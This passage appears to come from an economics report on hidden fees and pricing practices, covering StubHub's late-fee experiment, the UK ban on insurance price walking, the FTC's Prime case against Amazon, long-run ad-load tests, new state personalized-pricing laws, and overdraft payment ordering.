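Gabaix and Laibson give the example of a hotel room that costs $100 to supply. Guests overlook the cost of extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, then spend $20 on them. The extras cost the hotel nothing, so competition pushes the advertised price of the room down to $80. A rival now offers rooms at $100 with free extras and warns everyone about the $20. A guest who reads the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing her own phone. If she values the trouble of avoiding them at $10, her total cost is $90, compared with $100 at the rival. The rival's warning has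 shown her how to get a better deal from its competitor, so the rival gains no customers. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing.

In the full model, some guests know about the extras from the start. Let α be the share who overlook them, p̄ the most a hotel can charge for extras before guests refuse or complain, and e the cost of avoiding them. There is an equilibrium with hidden fees if

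α > e / p̄

In the example, e is $10 and p̄ is $20, so more than half of the guests must be unaware. A hotel that charges $20 for extras then earns more from the unaware guests alone than it would earn by charging everybody $10, the most that an aware guest would pay. If competition leaves hotels no profit, the prices are:

| Unaware guests | Room | Extras | Unaware guest's cost | Aware guest's cost, including trouble |
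|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $84 | $20 | $104 | $94 |
| 60% | $88 | $20 | $108 | $98 |
| 40% | $90 | $10 | $100 | $100 |

Hotels break even in every row. Unaware guests who pay the hidden fee subsidize aware guests through cheaper rooms, so people can lose from hidden fees even where no firm makes an unusual profit. As more guests learn to avoid the extras, those who remain unaware pay more, until the share of aware guests passes the threshold and hotels drop the high fee.

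Gabaix and Laibson's model depends on many people overlooking charges they could find out about. They cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine, although over the printer's life the ink cost ten times as much as the printer itself. They expect any given hidden fee to fade as people learn about it, but they expect firms to keep inventing new ones.

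### What StubHub learned by showing its fee late

In August 2015 StubHub, a ticket resale website, tested hiding its mandatory fee until checkout. Since January 2014 it had shown buyers the full price from the start. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the experiment, which covered several million US users. StubHub assigned each browser at random when its user first opened an event page. Half of the users continued to see full prices, while the other half saw only the seller's price until checkout, where StubHub added its fee of about 15%. The total price of a given ticket was the same in both groups.

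| Late fee compared with early fee | Difference |
|---|---|
| Spending per user | +21% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14% |
| Spending per buyer | +5% |
| Chance of selecting a ticket | +19% |
| Chance of buying after reaching the checkout | −45% |

Many people gave up when the fee appeared, but the lower opening prices had drawn so many more to the checkout that sales still rose. Buyers also chose more expensive tickets. Someone who wanted to spend $100 might pick a ticket listed at $100 and then find that it cost $115 with the fee. She could go back and look for one listed at $87, but fewer than a quarter of users in the late-fee group went back.

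Part of the extra spending got these buyers seats closer to the stage. But similar people who saw the full prices chose cheaper seats or bought nothing, which suggests that many of the extra purchases were not worth their full price to the buyers.

Experienced users were only somewhat less affected when StubHub showed fees late. Late fees raised spending by about 22% among new users and by 15% among those who had visited the site at least ten times. StubHub moved the whole site to late fees on September 1. Over the next three months, buyers who had seen late fees during the experiment spent as much as buyers seeing them for the first time. Late fees also didn't seem to drive customers away. Buyers from the late-fee group were about 3% less likely to stop using the site over the following year, though Blake and colleagues found no significant difference among people who had logged in before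 the experiment. A firm that tracked only sales and customer losses would have had no reason to go back to showing fees early.

Showing fees late does not always work this well. Blake and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 34,000 customers of a German cinema that hid its surcharge for 3D films until checkout. More people started an order, but enough dropped out at the end that sales did not change. StubHub's experiment varied only when the fee appeared, so it is indirect evidence about how high the company could have raised the fee.

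### Which fees sellers must now show early

In the United States, an FTC rule in force since May 2025 requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees, but not necessarily taxes or shipping, in advertised prices. Airlines have had to include fees in their advertised prices since 2012. In Britain, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has required advertised prices for most consumer purchases to include unavoidable charges since April 2025. Canada's Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million in 2019 for misleading fees revealed late in the purchase, according to *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021).

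These rules would stop StubHub from showing its fee late again, but they do not limit the size of the fee. They also do much less about charges customers can avoid, such as the parking and phone calls in the hotel example. A hotel that must include its resort fee in the advertised price can still charge whatever it likes for parking.

### How British insurers found loyal customers

Price walking means raising the price a little at each renewal for customers who do not switch. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, reported in September 2020 that the practice was widespread in home and motor insurance. Most of the firms it studied used customers' characteristics to predict who was least likely to switch, and used the predictions to help set renewal prices.

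Such predictions let a firm raise prices only where doing so is likely to increase profit. Suppose an insurer charges £300 for a policy that costs it £250, and is considering adding £20 at renewal. Its model predicts that the increase would cause 4% of one group of customers to leave, and 30% of another. For every 100 customers, profit would rise from £5,000 to £6,720 in the first group but fall to £4,900 in the second. The insurer therefore raises the price only for the first group, and can repeat the calculation a year later for those who stayed.

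Someone buying a new insurance policy often compares quotes on a website, where a few pounds can decide the sale. At renewal, many people just let the policy continue. Some insurers made leaving harder by requiring a phone call to stop automatic renewal. Johari and Schmit's theorem that a company should choose one price and keep it does not apply here, because it assumes each customer's limit stays fixed.

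For a typical level of risk, new customers paid an average of £285 for motor insurance, while those who had stayed for more than five years paid £370. *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (FCA, 2025) repeats the FCA's estimate that six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018 and would have saved £1.2 billion, or about £200 each, by paying the average for their risk. Some of that money paid for discounts to new customers, just as the hotel's extras paid for cheaper rooms, so it was not all profit for insurers.

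Customers who paid high premiums were less likely than others to understand how renewing affected the price. Those who did understand had to switch or haggle every year, which took time and raised insurers' costs of winning customers.

### The ban and its measured effects

Since January 1, 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. Insurers must also let people cancel automatic renewal by any method they could have used to buy the policy. The FCA expected the pricing rule to save customers £4.2 billion over ten years, including £2.5 billion on motor insurance.

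Four FCA economists checked the results in July 2025. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, collected records from 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, with about 80% and 57% of their markets. The records covered roughly a tenth of these firms' customers from 2019 to early 2024, and gave these average prices:

| | New customers, before ban | New customers, after ban | Existing customers, before ban | Existing customers, after ban |
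|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | £177 | £222 | £272 | £272 |
| Motor | £458 | £569 | £437 | £460 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell from £95 to £49, almost entirely because new customers paid more. In motor insurance, new customers already paid £21 more than existing ones, and that gap grew to £109. The FCA counts both changes as successes. For motor insurance, it reasons that existing customers are much safer to insure, so they had been overpaying even when they paid slightly less than new customers.

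That argument is fair, but it means the price gap alone is a poor test of the ban. A better test is the insurer's expected margin, the share of the price left after the claims it expects to pay. Before the ban, this margin rose steadily the longer a customer had stayed. Afterward it rose much less in both markets, which is good evidence that price walking declined. Several insurers changed how they estimated claims during the period, so the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

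To find out whether the ban lowered prices overall, Chan and colleagues had to separate its effect from inflation and the pandemic. They had no untouched group for comparison, because the rule applied to every insurer. They therefore used differences in how much the rule should have mattered:

1. Group policies that had the same insurer, seller, sales channel and type of cover.
2. Measure how steeply each group's margins rose with customers' loyalty before the ban.
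3. Check that prices in the groups with more and less price walking had followed similar trends before 2022.
4. Test whether prices afterward fell, relative to the other groups, where price walking had been steepest.

The ban cut motor insurance prices by an estimated average of £6.63 per policy, or a little over 1%, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. Over ten years, that amounts to about £1.6 billion, with a range of £163 million to £3 billion. The estimated effect on home insurance prices was not statistically significant. The effect may have been too small to detect, or weaker competition in that market may have kept insurers from cutting prices.

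The method would also miss any effect that was the same for all policies. If the ban made every insurer less willing to offer discounts, including those that had never walked their prices, the comparison between groups would not show it.

### Why a smaller gap need not lower the average price

A ban on price walking makes it more expensive to compete for new customers. Suppose an insurer has 900 renewing customers and expects to sign up 100 new ones, at a margin of £60 each. A £20 discount for new customers would attract another 100. Without the ban, the discount raises the profit on new customers from £6,000 to £8,000. With the ban, the insurer would also have to give the discount to its renewing customers, which would cost £18,000, so it doesn't offer one.

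Existing customers could then pay less and new customers more, with no change in the average price. The average could rise if insurers competed less. It could fall if they spent less on attracting customers who switch every year, or if they competed to keep customers for longer. The evaluation suggests that the average price fell slightly for motor insurance, but it is inconclusive for home insurance.

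The average home premium rose from £249 to £261 while the gap narrowed. But the amount insurers expected to pay in claims on a home policy also rose, from £92 to £138, so the ban may not have caused the increase. Existing customers gained, because they paid the same as before despite these higher costs.

### What the insurance data could not settle

Despite its size, the study by Chan and colleagues cannot show which kinds of people gained from the ban, or whether it protected those with the least money to spare, because its records describe policies and not household incomes. The loyal customers who now pay less may include wealthy people who never bothered to shop around, as well as people who struggle to do so. Some of the new customers who now pay more may be expert bargain hunters, but others may have switched every year because they were short of money.

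They also could not say whether the quality of cover changed. Average claim payments held steady and cover limits rose on many home policies, but motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves. Switching was hard to measure because the data showed only that a customer had left one insurer. Long-standing customers left less often after the ban and newer ones slightly more often, as the FCA had expected.

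Complying cost small insurers an average of £5 million at the start and £0.8 million a year afterward, more than twice what the FCA had predicted. Large insurers spent less than predicted at the start, an average of £6.3 million, but more than predicted afterward, at £1.2 million a year. These averages come from only 11 firms that chose to respond, and firms with high costs may have been more likely to do so.

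Insurers can also get around the ban. One way is to launch a cheap brand, attract customers, raise its price for everyone, and then start again with another brand. Another is to rename the existing policy "Silver" or "Gold" and sell a new "Bronze" version at a lower price. The number of basic "essentials" car policies has almost tripled since the ban, according to the comparison site Go.Compare. That could be avoidance or a response to customers looking for cheaper cover while other bills rose. The FCA's supervisors found that most breaches of the rule came from technical errors, and they judge suspicious brands and tiers case by case.

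### Joining and leaving Amazon Prime

A subscription can keep charging people who meant to leave, or who never meant to join. Amazon Prime, which includes fast delivery and streaming, cost $139 a year or $14.99 a month in 2023 and brought in $25 billion a year, according to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023). The complaint also states that Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by how many subscribers Prime had. That number is a proxy objective, because it counts someone who joined by accident the same as a satisfied member.

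Shoppers on their way to the checkout met a page with a large orange button offering free two-day shipping. The button enrolled them in Prime, while the link for declining was much harder to notice. Leaving took longer:

1. The subscriber searched through several menus for a button marked "End Membership".
2. Clicking the button did not end the membership. It opened a process that Amazon had named Iliad, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War.
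3. The subscriber then went through pages that advertised Prime's benefits and offered other plans.
4. She had to confirm on three pages that she wanted to leave (Fortune, 2025).

The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel Amazon Prime, compared with one or two clicks to join. Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced this process, called Iliad, according to internal documents obtained by the news site Insider. Some customers who stayed may have accepted an offer they liked, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. But the FTC alleges that Amazon's staff developed simpler versions and that executives slowed or rejected them because they would have hurt profits.

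Internal messages suggest that managers also knew about the accidental sign-ups. One called unwanted subscriptions "an unspoken cancer", and another said that "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world". A memo rejected a clearer sign-up page because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. The FTC alleges that in June 2019 a senior vice president told staff not to fix the problem unless they could do so without losing subscribers. As with Project Nessie, people made these choices, but software that showed every team how a clearer page affected sign-ups would have encouraged the same choices.

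Amazon said that the FTC's claims were false and argued that it disclosed Prime's terms at the same time as it obtained customers' consent to be billed. On September 17, 2025, Judge John Chun rejected that argument because the law requires a seller to disclose the terms before it collects billing details (Courthouse News). He left a jury to decide whether cancellation had been simple (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). The trial began on September 22, and Amazon settled three days later, before the jury reached a verdict.

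Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to settle the FTC's lawsuit over Prime. The FTC estimates that 35 million people had joined Prime without meaning to or had trouble cancelling, so the refunds average about $43 per person. Amazon must also show a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the price and renewal terms during sign-up, and let people cancel as easily as they joined. The company said it had always followed the law (PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*) and had already made the required changes, some of them years earlier (Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025). The FTC agrees that Amazon had simplified cancellation for at least some subscribers, but says the company did so under pressure, shortly before the lawsuit in 2023.

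The $2.5 billion equals about five weeks of Prime fees at the 2023 rate. Whether the old design paid for itself depends on how much Amazon earned from people who would otherwise have left or never joined, and neither side has published that figure.

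## Whether complaints, lost customers and new laws hold prices down

Amazon made Prime easier to cancel shortly before the FTC sued it, and Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks of a critical report. Optimists can take both events as signs that firms can extract only so much from customers. A firm that takes too much loses customers, gets bad publicity or provokes a new law, and a firm that foresees this will stop sooner. How well this protects people depends on whether they notice what the firm is doing and can go elsewhere.

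### Customers who stop buying

Managers often say they avoid changing prices for fear of antagonizing customers. Anderson and Simester (2010), in *Price Stickiness and Customer Antagonism*, tested this fear in a 28-month randomized experiment with more than 50,000 customers. They studied people who had bought a product and later saw the same retailer selling it for less.

These customers bought less from the retailer afterward, including less of its other products, and many stopped buying from it. The reaction was strongest among the most valuable customers, who had bought recently and paid the highest prices. Average revenue per customer in this group fell by over $90, and the retailer's total profit fell by about $155,000. The effect lasted for the full 28 months, and Anderson and Simester found it again at a second firm that sold a different kind of product. A few-day test of the lower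 price would have missed nearly all of this loss.

But these customers were reacting to a discount offered after they had bought. The experiment is good evidence that customers punish price differences they can see, but it does not show that they punish high prices. A retailer can avoid this reaction by keeping its price high all year, or by sending the discount privately to people who have not yet bought.

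Experiments on *price discrimination* with public prices support the same conclusion. In *Behavioral reactions to price discrimination*, sellers tended to avoid charging people different prices when everyone could see the prices. Customers were less likely to buy if someone else paid less, even when their own price was below the most they would have paid. But sellers with public prices also more often set prices too high for customers with a low willingness to pay. In the download example, a single price of $6 is likewise too high for two of the five buyers.

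### Tests that run for months

Ads are part of what users put up with in exchange for a free service, so a company can test the number of ads much as it would test a price. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments measuring whether people who use Google's search engine learn to ignore its ads.

Changing the ads on a page affects clicks at once, which hides any slower change in people's habits. To separate the two, Hohnhold and colleagues showed one group of users a changed page, usually for about three months, and then gave that group and a comparison group identical pages. If the first group still clicked less, the cause had to be what those users had learned. To track the change as it happened, the researchers also showed the changed page each day to a fresh sample of people who nearly always saw the ordinary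 one. The first group and the fresh sample were then seeing the same page, so any difference in their clicks showed how far the first group's habits had shifted.

Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people became less willing to click on any ad after seeing poor ones, and more willing after seeing good ones. They measured quality by how relevant the ad was and how good the page behind it was. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. The researchers write that this was good for both the business and users, though their summary gives no revenue figures. The blindness penalty in Google's ad auction also serves to keep people willing to click on ads.

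Pandora, an internet radio service, ran a much longer test. From June 2014 it varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners and kept each of them at the same level for 21 months. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report the results for the final month:

| | Fewest ads | Usual number | Most ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ads heard per hour | 2.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
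| Hours of listening (usual = 100) | 101.8 | 100 | 97.1 |
| Days of listening (usual = 100) | 101.7 | 100 | 97.4 |

In an experiment on Pandora, each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2%. Playing 1% more ads reduced listening by only about 0.02% early in the experiment, but the effect grew for 12 to 15 months and ended at about 0.07%. A test of a month or two would therefore have found only about a third of the loss. Most of the decline came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped using it, and much less came from people who listened less each day.

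More ads also led some listeners to pay $4.99 a month for the ad-free version. For each additional ad per hour, the share who subscribed rose by 0.14 percentage points, while the share who had stopped listening rose by 0.34 points. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users, in which the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months but the effect on listening took more than a year. A six-month test would therefore measure the whole gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss of listeners.

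### How a longer test moves the best price

Suppose a streaming service plays 10 ads an hour and earns the same amount from each, and its users listen for 100 hours in total. Each extra ad per hour reduces listening by 4 hours in the first month but by 12 hours after a year and a half. The later loss is three times the early one, as at Pandora, but these listeners react much more strongly than Pandora's.

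| Ads per hour | Hours in first month | Ads played in first month | Hours later | Ads played later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 104 | 936 | 112 | 1,008 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 92 | 1,104 | 76 | 912 |
| 15 | 80 | 1,200 | 40 | 600 |

If the service ran the test for only a month, it would calculate that it should raise the number of ads to 17 or 18 an hour, but the later figures show that it should cut the number to 9.

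In the example, playing 10% more ads reduces listening by 4% at first and 12% in the end, so the total number of ads heard rises at first but ends up lower than before. At Pandora, the same increase reduced listening by only 0.2% at first and 0.7% in the end, so the total would have risen either way. The group with the most ads heard 38% more per hour and listened about 3% less, so it heard roughly 34% more ads in total. An estimate from the first month would have been about 37%.

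The short test overstated the gain at Pandora, but probably not by enough to change the decision. The extra ads might have sold for less, and Pandora loses years of future revenue when a listener leaves. Goli and colleagues could not publish that calculation because their agreement with Pandora barred them from discussing what the company should do.

Facebook's users seem to react just as weakly to ads. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 1,810 volunteers a browser extension that hid 82% of the ads, and those people spent only 6% more time on the platform.

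A longer test can also favor a higher price. Xu (2026), in *Reference-Dependent Pricing*, set different prices on more than 800 vending machines for three to six months, then set the same discounted prices on all the machines. The number of customers fell right after a price increase but recovered over time. If customers are getting used to the new price, a firm that measures for only a week will overestimate how many it will lose, and will charge less than a firm that measures for a year.

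### Customers who have nowhere else to go

Google's longer tests led it to show fewer ads to its users, who could respond to seeing too many. The tests also showed that advertisers kept spending after price increases, so measuring for longer did not protect them in the same way.

People have little chance to respond to many of the charges described so far. StubHub's buyers did not leave in larger numbers when the company showed its fee late. Advertisers blamed each other for Google's price increases, and tenants will rarely move over a rent increase of $25 a month. In each case, a longer test would mostly have reassured the firm.

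The risk of losing customers can restrain a firm even less when better data show which customers would leave. At Pandora, listeners aged 55 and over were twice as likely as those under 25 to respond to more ads by subscribing, while younger listeners were more likely to quit. Goli and colleagues describe later work that found that moving ads from some listeners to others could raise profit from subscriptions without reducing profit from ads, though it might leave listeners worse off. A company that did this would play fewer ads to listeners who might quit and more to those who would subscribe to avoid them.

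### Pricing under threat of regulation

A firm that has no fear of losing customers may still worry that legislators will regulate it. Glazer and McMillan (1992), in *Pricing by the Firm Under Regulatory Threat*, model a monopolist that sets its price under the threat that any legislator can propose a bill to regulate it. A legislator who proposes a bill spends time and effort K, but every legislator gains B if anyone proposes one. B grows as the firm's price rises.

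Each legislator would like somebody else to do the work. A legislator who acts gets B − K, and one who waits gets B only if another acts. In equilibrium the two choices are equally good, which requires the chance that all the others do nothing to be K/B. Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, sets out what follows for N legislators if B is greater than K:

chance of regulation = 1 − (K / B)^(N / (N − 1))

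Suppose a firm has no costs and sells 100 − p units a year at a price of p dollars. It values each year's profit about 10% less than the previous year's and would earn nothing once regulated. Proposing a bill would cost either of the two legislators $8,000. The benefit of regulation is the value, over all later years, of the sales that the high price prevents.

| Price | Yearly profit | Benefit of regulation | Chance of regulation each year | Expected lifetime profit |
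|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2,500 | $12,500 | 59% | $3,600 |
| $45 | $2,475 | $10,125 | 38% | $5,200 |
| $40 | $2,400 | $8,000 | 0% | $24,000 |

The threat of legislation lowers the firm's best price from $50 to $40. At $40, the firm gives up 4% of its yearly profit, and no legislator finds a bill worth pursuing. The firm has no reason to go lower, so the price stays at the most that legislators will tolerate.

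The threat of regulation is weaker when more legislators could act. With ten legislators instead of two, the chance of regulation at $50 falls from 59% to 39%, because each has more colleagues who might act instead. The threat also depends on legislators seeing the price. If every customer is charged a different price, legislators may not know that B has become large enough to justify a bill. In Saglam's simulations, a firm still holds its price down when legislators do not know its costs, but they can see what it charges.

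### Oil prices on the evening news

Erfle and McMillan (1990), in *Media, Political Pressure, and the Firm*, tested whether political pressure held prices down during the 1979 oil crisis. They compared prices at the major US oil companies with those at less visible ones, and used the amount of television coverage of the crisis as their measure of political pressure. When coverage was heavier, the major companies charged less for home heating oil relative to the others. The study found no such pattern for residual fuel oil, which power companies bought. Households see the price of heating oil directly, so a high price for it was probably more likely to lose politicians votes.

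*Regulation via Threats*, a companion study by Erfle, McMillan and Grofman (1990), found that large oil companies showed less restraint when the government was busy with other matters or when they could blame higher prices on trouble in the Middle East. Amazon allegedly used the holidays in a similar way when it raised its ad surcharges.

Ellison and Wolfram (2006) point out in *Coordinating on Lower Prices* that news coverage is an imperfect measure of the pressure to hold prices down, because high prices make news. They studied drug companies in 1993, when President Clinton's health care plan seemed likely to bring price controls. The companies with the most to lose, judged by their sales to the elderly and the remaining life of their patents, were more likely to limit their price increases to one common percentage.

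Each drug company had a reason to leave restraint to the others, since restraint by any of them made price controls less likely for all. The industry's trade group asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce a joint limit. The department refused, but Ellison and Wolfram find that the companies coordinated anyway on published list prices, which politicians could see. Many buyers paid less through private discounts. Price controls never came, and the reform failed in 1994.

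These studies support the claim that political pressure can hold prices down. They also suggest that it works best on a few visible firms and prices, and only while people are paying attention. Thousands of small changes to fees and renewal terms would attract much less attention.

### What the new state laws forbid

Legislators have acted on some of these threats. The law firm Greenberg Traurig summarizes the state laws in *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, and another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, describes New York's in more detail. The last column of this table is an inference from the terms they describe.

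| Law | Starts | What it forbids | What it allows | How a firm could keep its margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, notice rule | November 2025 | Personalized prices without a notice | Personalized prices with a notice | Display the notice |
| New York, One Fair Price Act (not yet law) | 180 days after it becomes law | Different prices for the same product, set by algorithm from personal data | Genuine discounts, loyalty programs, some insurance and credit pricing | Raise prices for everyone at busy times |
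| Maryland | October 2026 | A higher food price for one person, set from personal data | Promotions, loyalty programs, subscriptions, cost differences | Set prices for groups |
| Connecticut | July 2027 | Personalized prices in shops and delivery services | Specified discounts, loyalty programs, offers to win or keep customers | Raise list prices and discount for people who might leave |
| New Jersey | August 2027 | Grocery prices that vary with personal data | Public discounts on equal terms, loyalty discounts, some cost differences | Raise shelf prices and offer public discounts |
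| California, AB 325 | January 2026 | Shared pricing algorithms used in a conspiracy or forced on others | Personalized prices | Personalize prices with its own customers' data |

New York's One Fair Price Act would go furthest, since it would cover most goods and services and also ban collecting personal data for this purpose. Prices could still change with demand if they were the same for everyone, but a firm that changed them more than once a day would have to disclose this and explain what causes the changes. Fines would rise from at most $1,000 per violation under the notice rule to $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for later ones, or the profit from the violation if that is larger. Without the link to profit, a large firm could treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

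The legislature passed the bill on June 4, and Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31, 2026, to decide on it. She could sign it on condition that lawmakers change it next year. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, reports that Hochul reached such deals on at least five of the 61 bills she acted on in late November.

Maryland's law is much narrower. It applies to food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and to delivery services, and covers only food that is exempt from sales tax. Lawmakers removed a provision that would also have banned using personal data to set higher prices for a group of consumers, so a chain could probably use its data to identify a group of customers in a hurry and charge them more. The state must also give a firm 45 days to correct a violation, with no penalty if it does.

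New Jersey's law covers groups as well as individuals, and its definition of groceries includes cleaning products, pet food and cosmetics. From February 2027 it also bars stores from installing new electronic shelf labels for a year while a state agency studies them.

In Connecticut, online sellers outside retail and delivery will have to display the notice "This price was increased using your personal data", unless the price is discounted or a genuine market price. Unlike New York's notice, this tells shoppers whether they are paying more or less than other people, and the experiment with public prices suggests that this is the information customers react to. A firm can easily avoid the notice by raising the list price for everybody and using the data to decide who gets a discount.

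California's AB 325 is aimed at competitors that share pricing software, and does not limit what one firm does with its own customers' data. The law does not define what counts as coercing someone to adopt a recommended price, so courts will have to decide.

The FTC's proposed policy is similar to New York's notice rule. Under it, a business may be breaking the law if it does not tell customers how it uses their data to set a price.

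### Why a ban on price differences may not lower prices

Exemptions for discounts protect the benefits that defenders of personalized pricing care about, such as cheaper tickets for students, but they also let firms do what the law forbids by calling it a discount. Connecticut exempts offers that keep customers from leaving, so the pharmacy in the FTC staff's example could probably still send its discount codes.

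New Jersey's law and New York's bill make this harder by requiring a discount to be available on the same terms to everyone who qualifies. The seller with five buyers could not then send each of them a private coupon. But if the three who would pay least are all over 65, the seller could set a list price of $8, publicly offer seniors $5 off, and take in $25, compared with $18 at the best single price.

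None of these laws limits how high a price can go if it is the same for everyone. Under a ban on personalized prices, ZipRecruiter could still have raised its price from $99 to $327 for every employer.

### Free speech and the first results

Courts may narrow the laws before anyone can measure their effects. On September 29, 2026, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of New York's law on rent-setting software. Devlin (2026), in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test for Personalized Pricing Laws*, explains that Caproni treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. A state can restrict such speech only if the restriction fits the state's purpose reasonably well, and Caproni thought the law would probably fail that test, though she called it a "close call". Devlin thinks the same reasoning could threaten the One Fair Price Act, because it also restricts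 how businesses use software recommendations. The argument is less of a threat to laws that require only a notice, because they let firms keep using the recommendations.

It is too early to know whether these laws lower prices. Only New York's notice rule has been in force for a year, Maryland's law is two months old, and the consumer rules in Connecticut and New Jersey do not start until 2027. Britain's ban on price walking cut motor premiums by only about 1%, which suggests these laws will have a similarly small effect.

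Maryland is a good place to study the effect of a new law, because its restrictions exempt stores just below 15,000 square feet. Researchers could compare these stores with slightly larger ones before and after October 2026. They would need to record average prices as well as the differences in what customers pay, since a store could remove those differences by charging everyone the higher price.

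## Whether households and public services lose their reserves

None of the new pricing laws limits the total a household pays to all its suppliers. This matters if many charges, each small enough to tolerate, can together use up the money a family keeps for emergencies. Testing this fairly requires a measure of reserves, such as savings or unused credit, and a comparison group, since a recession or a rise in wages can change everyone's savings at once. It also requires a change in how much firms take from customers that is not caused by the customers' own finances, because people who run short of money pay more late fees whatever firms do. Lawsuits over bank overdrafts in the United States came close to meeting all three requirements.

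### How the order of payments multiplies fees

When a customer spends more than her account holds, her bank can cover the difference and charge an overdraft fee, typically $35. *In the Red* (Di Maggio, Ma and Williams, 2021) studies banks that processed each day's payments from largest to smallest, regardless of the order in which the customer made them.

Suppose a customer has $400. She pays a $50 electricity bill, buys $50 of groceries and then pays $500 in rent.

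| Order of processing | Balance after each payment, before fees | Fees |
|---|---|---|
| As she made them | $350, $300, −$200 | $35 |
| Largest first | −$100, −$150, −$200 | $105 |

She buys the same things and overdraws by the same $200 but pays three times as much in fees, even though the bank has not raised any of its listed prices.

A customer can pay overdraft fees even when her money covers her spending. NBER's *Bank Ordering of Debit Charges and the Use of Payday Lenders* (2021) describes a customer who starts the day with $500, spends $570 and later deposits $70. If the bank processes payments in the order they were made, she pays few fees or none and ends the day at zero. But if it processes the largest first, she can pay two fees and end the day $70 overdrawn.

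Banks argued that posting larger payments first made sure important ones such as rent went through. That defense is reasonable if the bank would otherwise refuse the rent, but not if it covers all the payments anyway and charges for each one. About half of the 50 largest US banks still used this order in 2016. Banks could also buy help with it from other companies. In Financial Health Network's *The Ends of the Month*, the former owner of a payments company recalls that a sister company mainly helped banks post larger payments first.

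At several large banks, about 9% of accounts had more than ten overdrafts in a year, and their holders paid 79% of all overdraft fees. A customer who leaves an overdraft unpaid for about two months can lose her account, and because banks share records, she can then be unable to open one elsewhere for up to five years.

Since 2010, US banks have needed a customer's consent before charging for overdrafts at cash machines and on debit card purchases. Di Maggio and colleagues judge that this rule had a limited effect, partly because many customers were unsure whether they had agreed.

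### What happened when banks had to stop

Customers sued many banks over the practice, and Di Maggio and colleagues collected 37 cases that ended in settlements. Some settlements required the bank to stop, while others required only compensation. JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo stopped, but Bank of America and Citibank did not. The outcome depended partly on legal details that customers are unlikely to have known, such as whether a bank's contract sent disputes to private arbitration.

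The study compares zip codes that had branches of banks that stopped with other zip codes, at most seven miles away, that had branches of sued banks that did not. These are the estimated effects on low-income borrowers:

| Average per borrower | Earlier effect | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Payday loans | −$84 a quarter in the first year (16%) | −$50 |
| Installment loans | −$200 a quarter in the first year (6%) | −$264 |
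| Credit card limit | +$190 after two years | +$335 |
| Credit card balance | +$110 after two years | +$195 |

Payday loans are small, expensive loans that borrowers usually repay from their next paycheck. Overdraft lending appears to have shrunk, judging by the banks' accounts, when it should have grown if people had simply switched from payday loans to cheaper overdrafts. Payday lenders also approved the same share of applicants as before. The most likely explanation is that some people had been taking out payday loans to repay their banks. In that case, the banks' fees had damaged their customers' finances in a way that the banks' own records would not show.

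Households in the affected areas also spent about $44 more a quarter on their homes and cars, and $14 more on food and clothing. Credit scores improved within three years. The study has no data on savings, but card limits rose by $140 more than card balances, so borrowers had more unused credit to draw on in an emergency. Their cash savings could still have fallen, because people who can borrow more easily may save less.

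This is good causal evidence that one way of charging fees weakened poor households' finances. The courts did not assign settlements at random, but borrowing followed similar trends in both sets of zip codes before the settlements, and there were no effects in richer areas, where few people overdraw. Di Maggio, Ma and Williams (2025) reach the same conclusions in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*. However, the practice was a fixed rule, so the study provides no evidence about software that learns what customers will tolerate.

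The reform also made banks that had to stop the practice up to 2% more likely to close a branch, mostly in low-income areas where they already had few branches. Mortgage and small business lending in those areas did not fall.

Limits on the size of overdraft fees may have larger side effects. Liberty Street Economics' *Hold the Check* (2021) reports that when some banks no longer had to obey such limits, they charged more but also covered more overdrafts and bounced fewer checks, and more low-income households had checking accounts. A bank that can charge only a small fee for an overdraft has less reason to cover a risky customer's payments. Banning banks from processing the largest payments first removes only the extra fees and keeps the fee for a genuine overdraft, which may be why it did more good.

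### The rent level at which homelessness rises faster

Rent takes far more of a household's budget than bank fees do, but nobody has found as clean a test of how higher rents affect reserves. Researchers have instead studied homelessness, which often begins after a household has run out of savings and other options.

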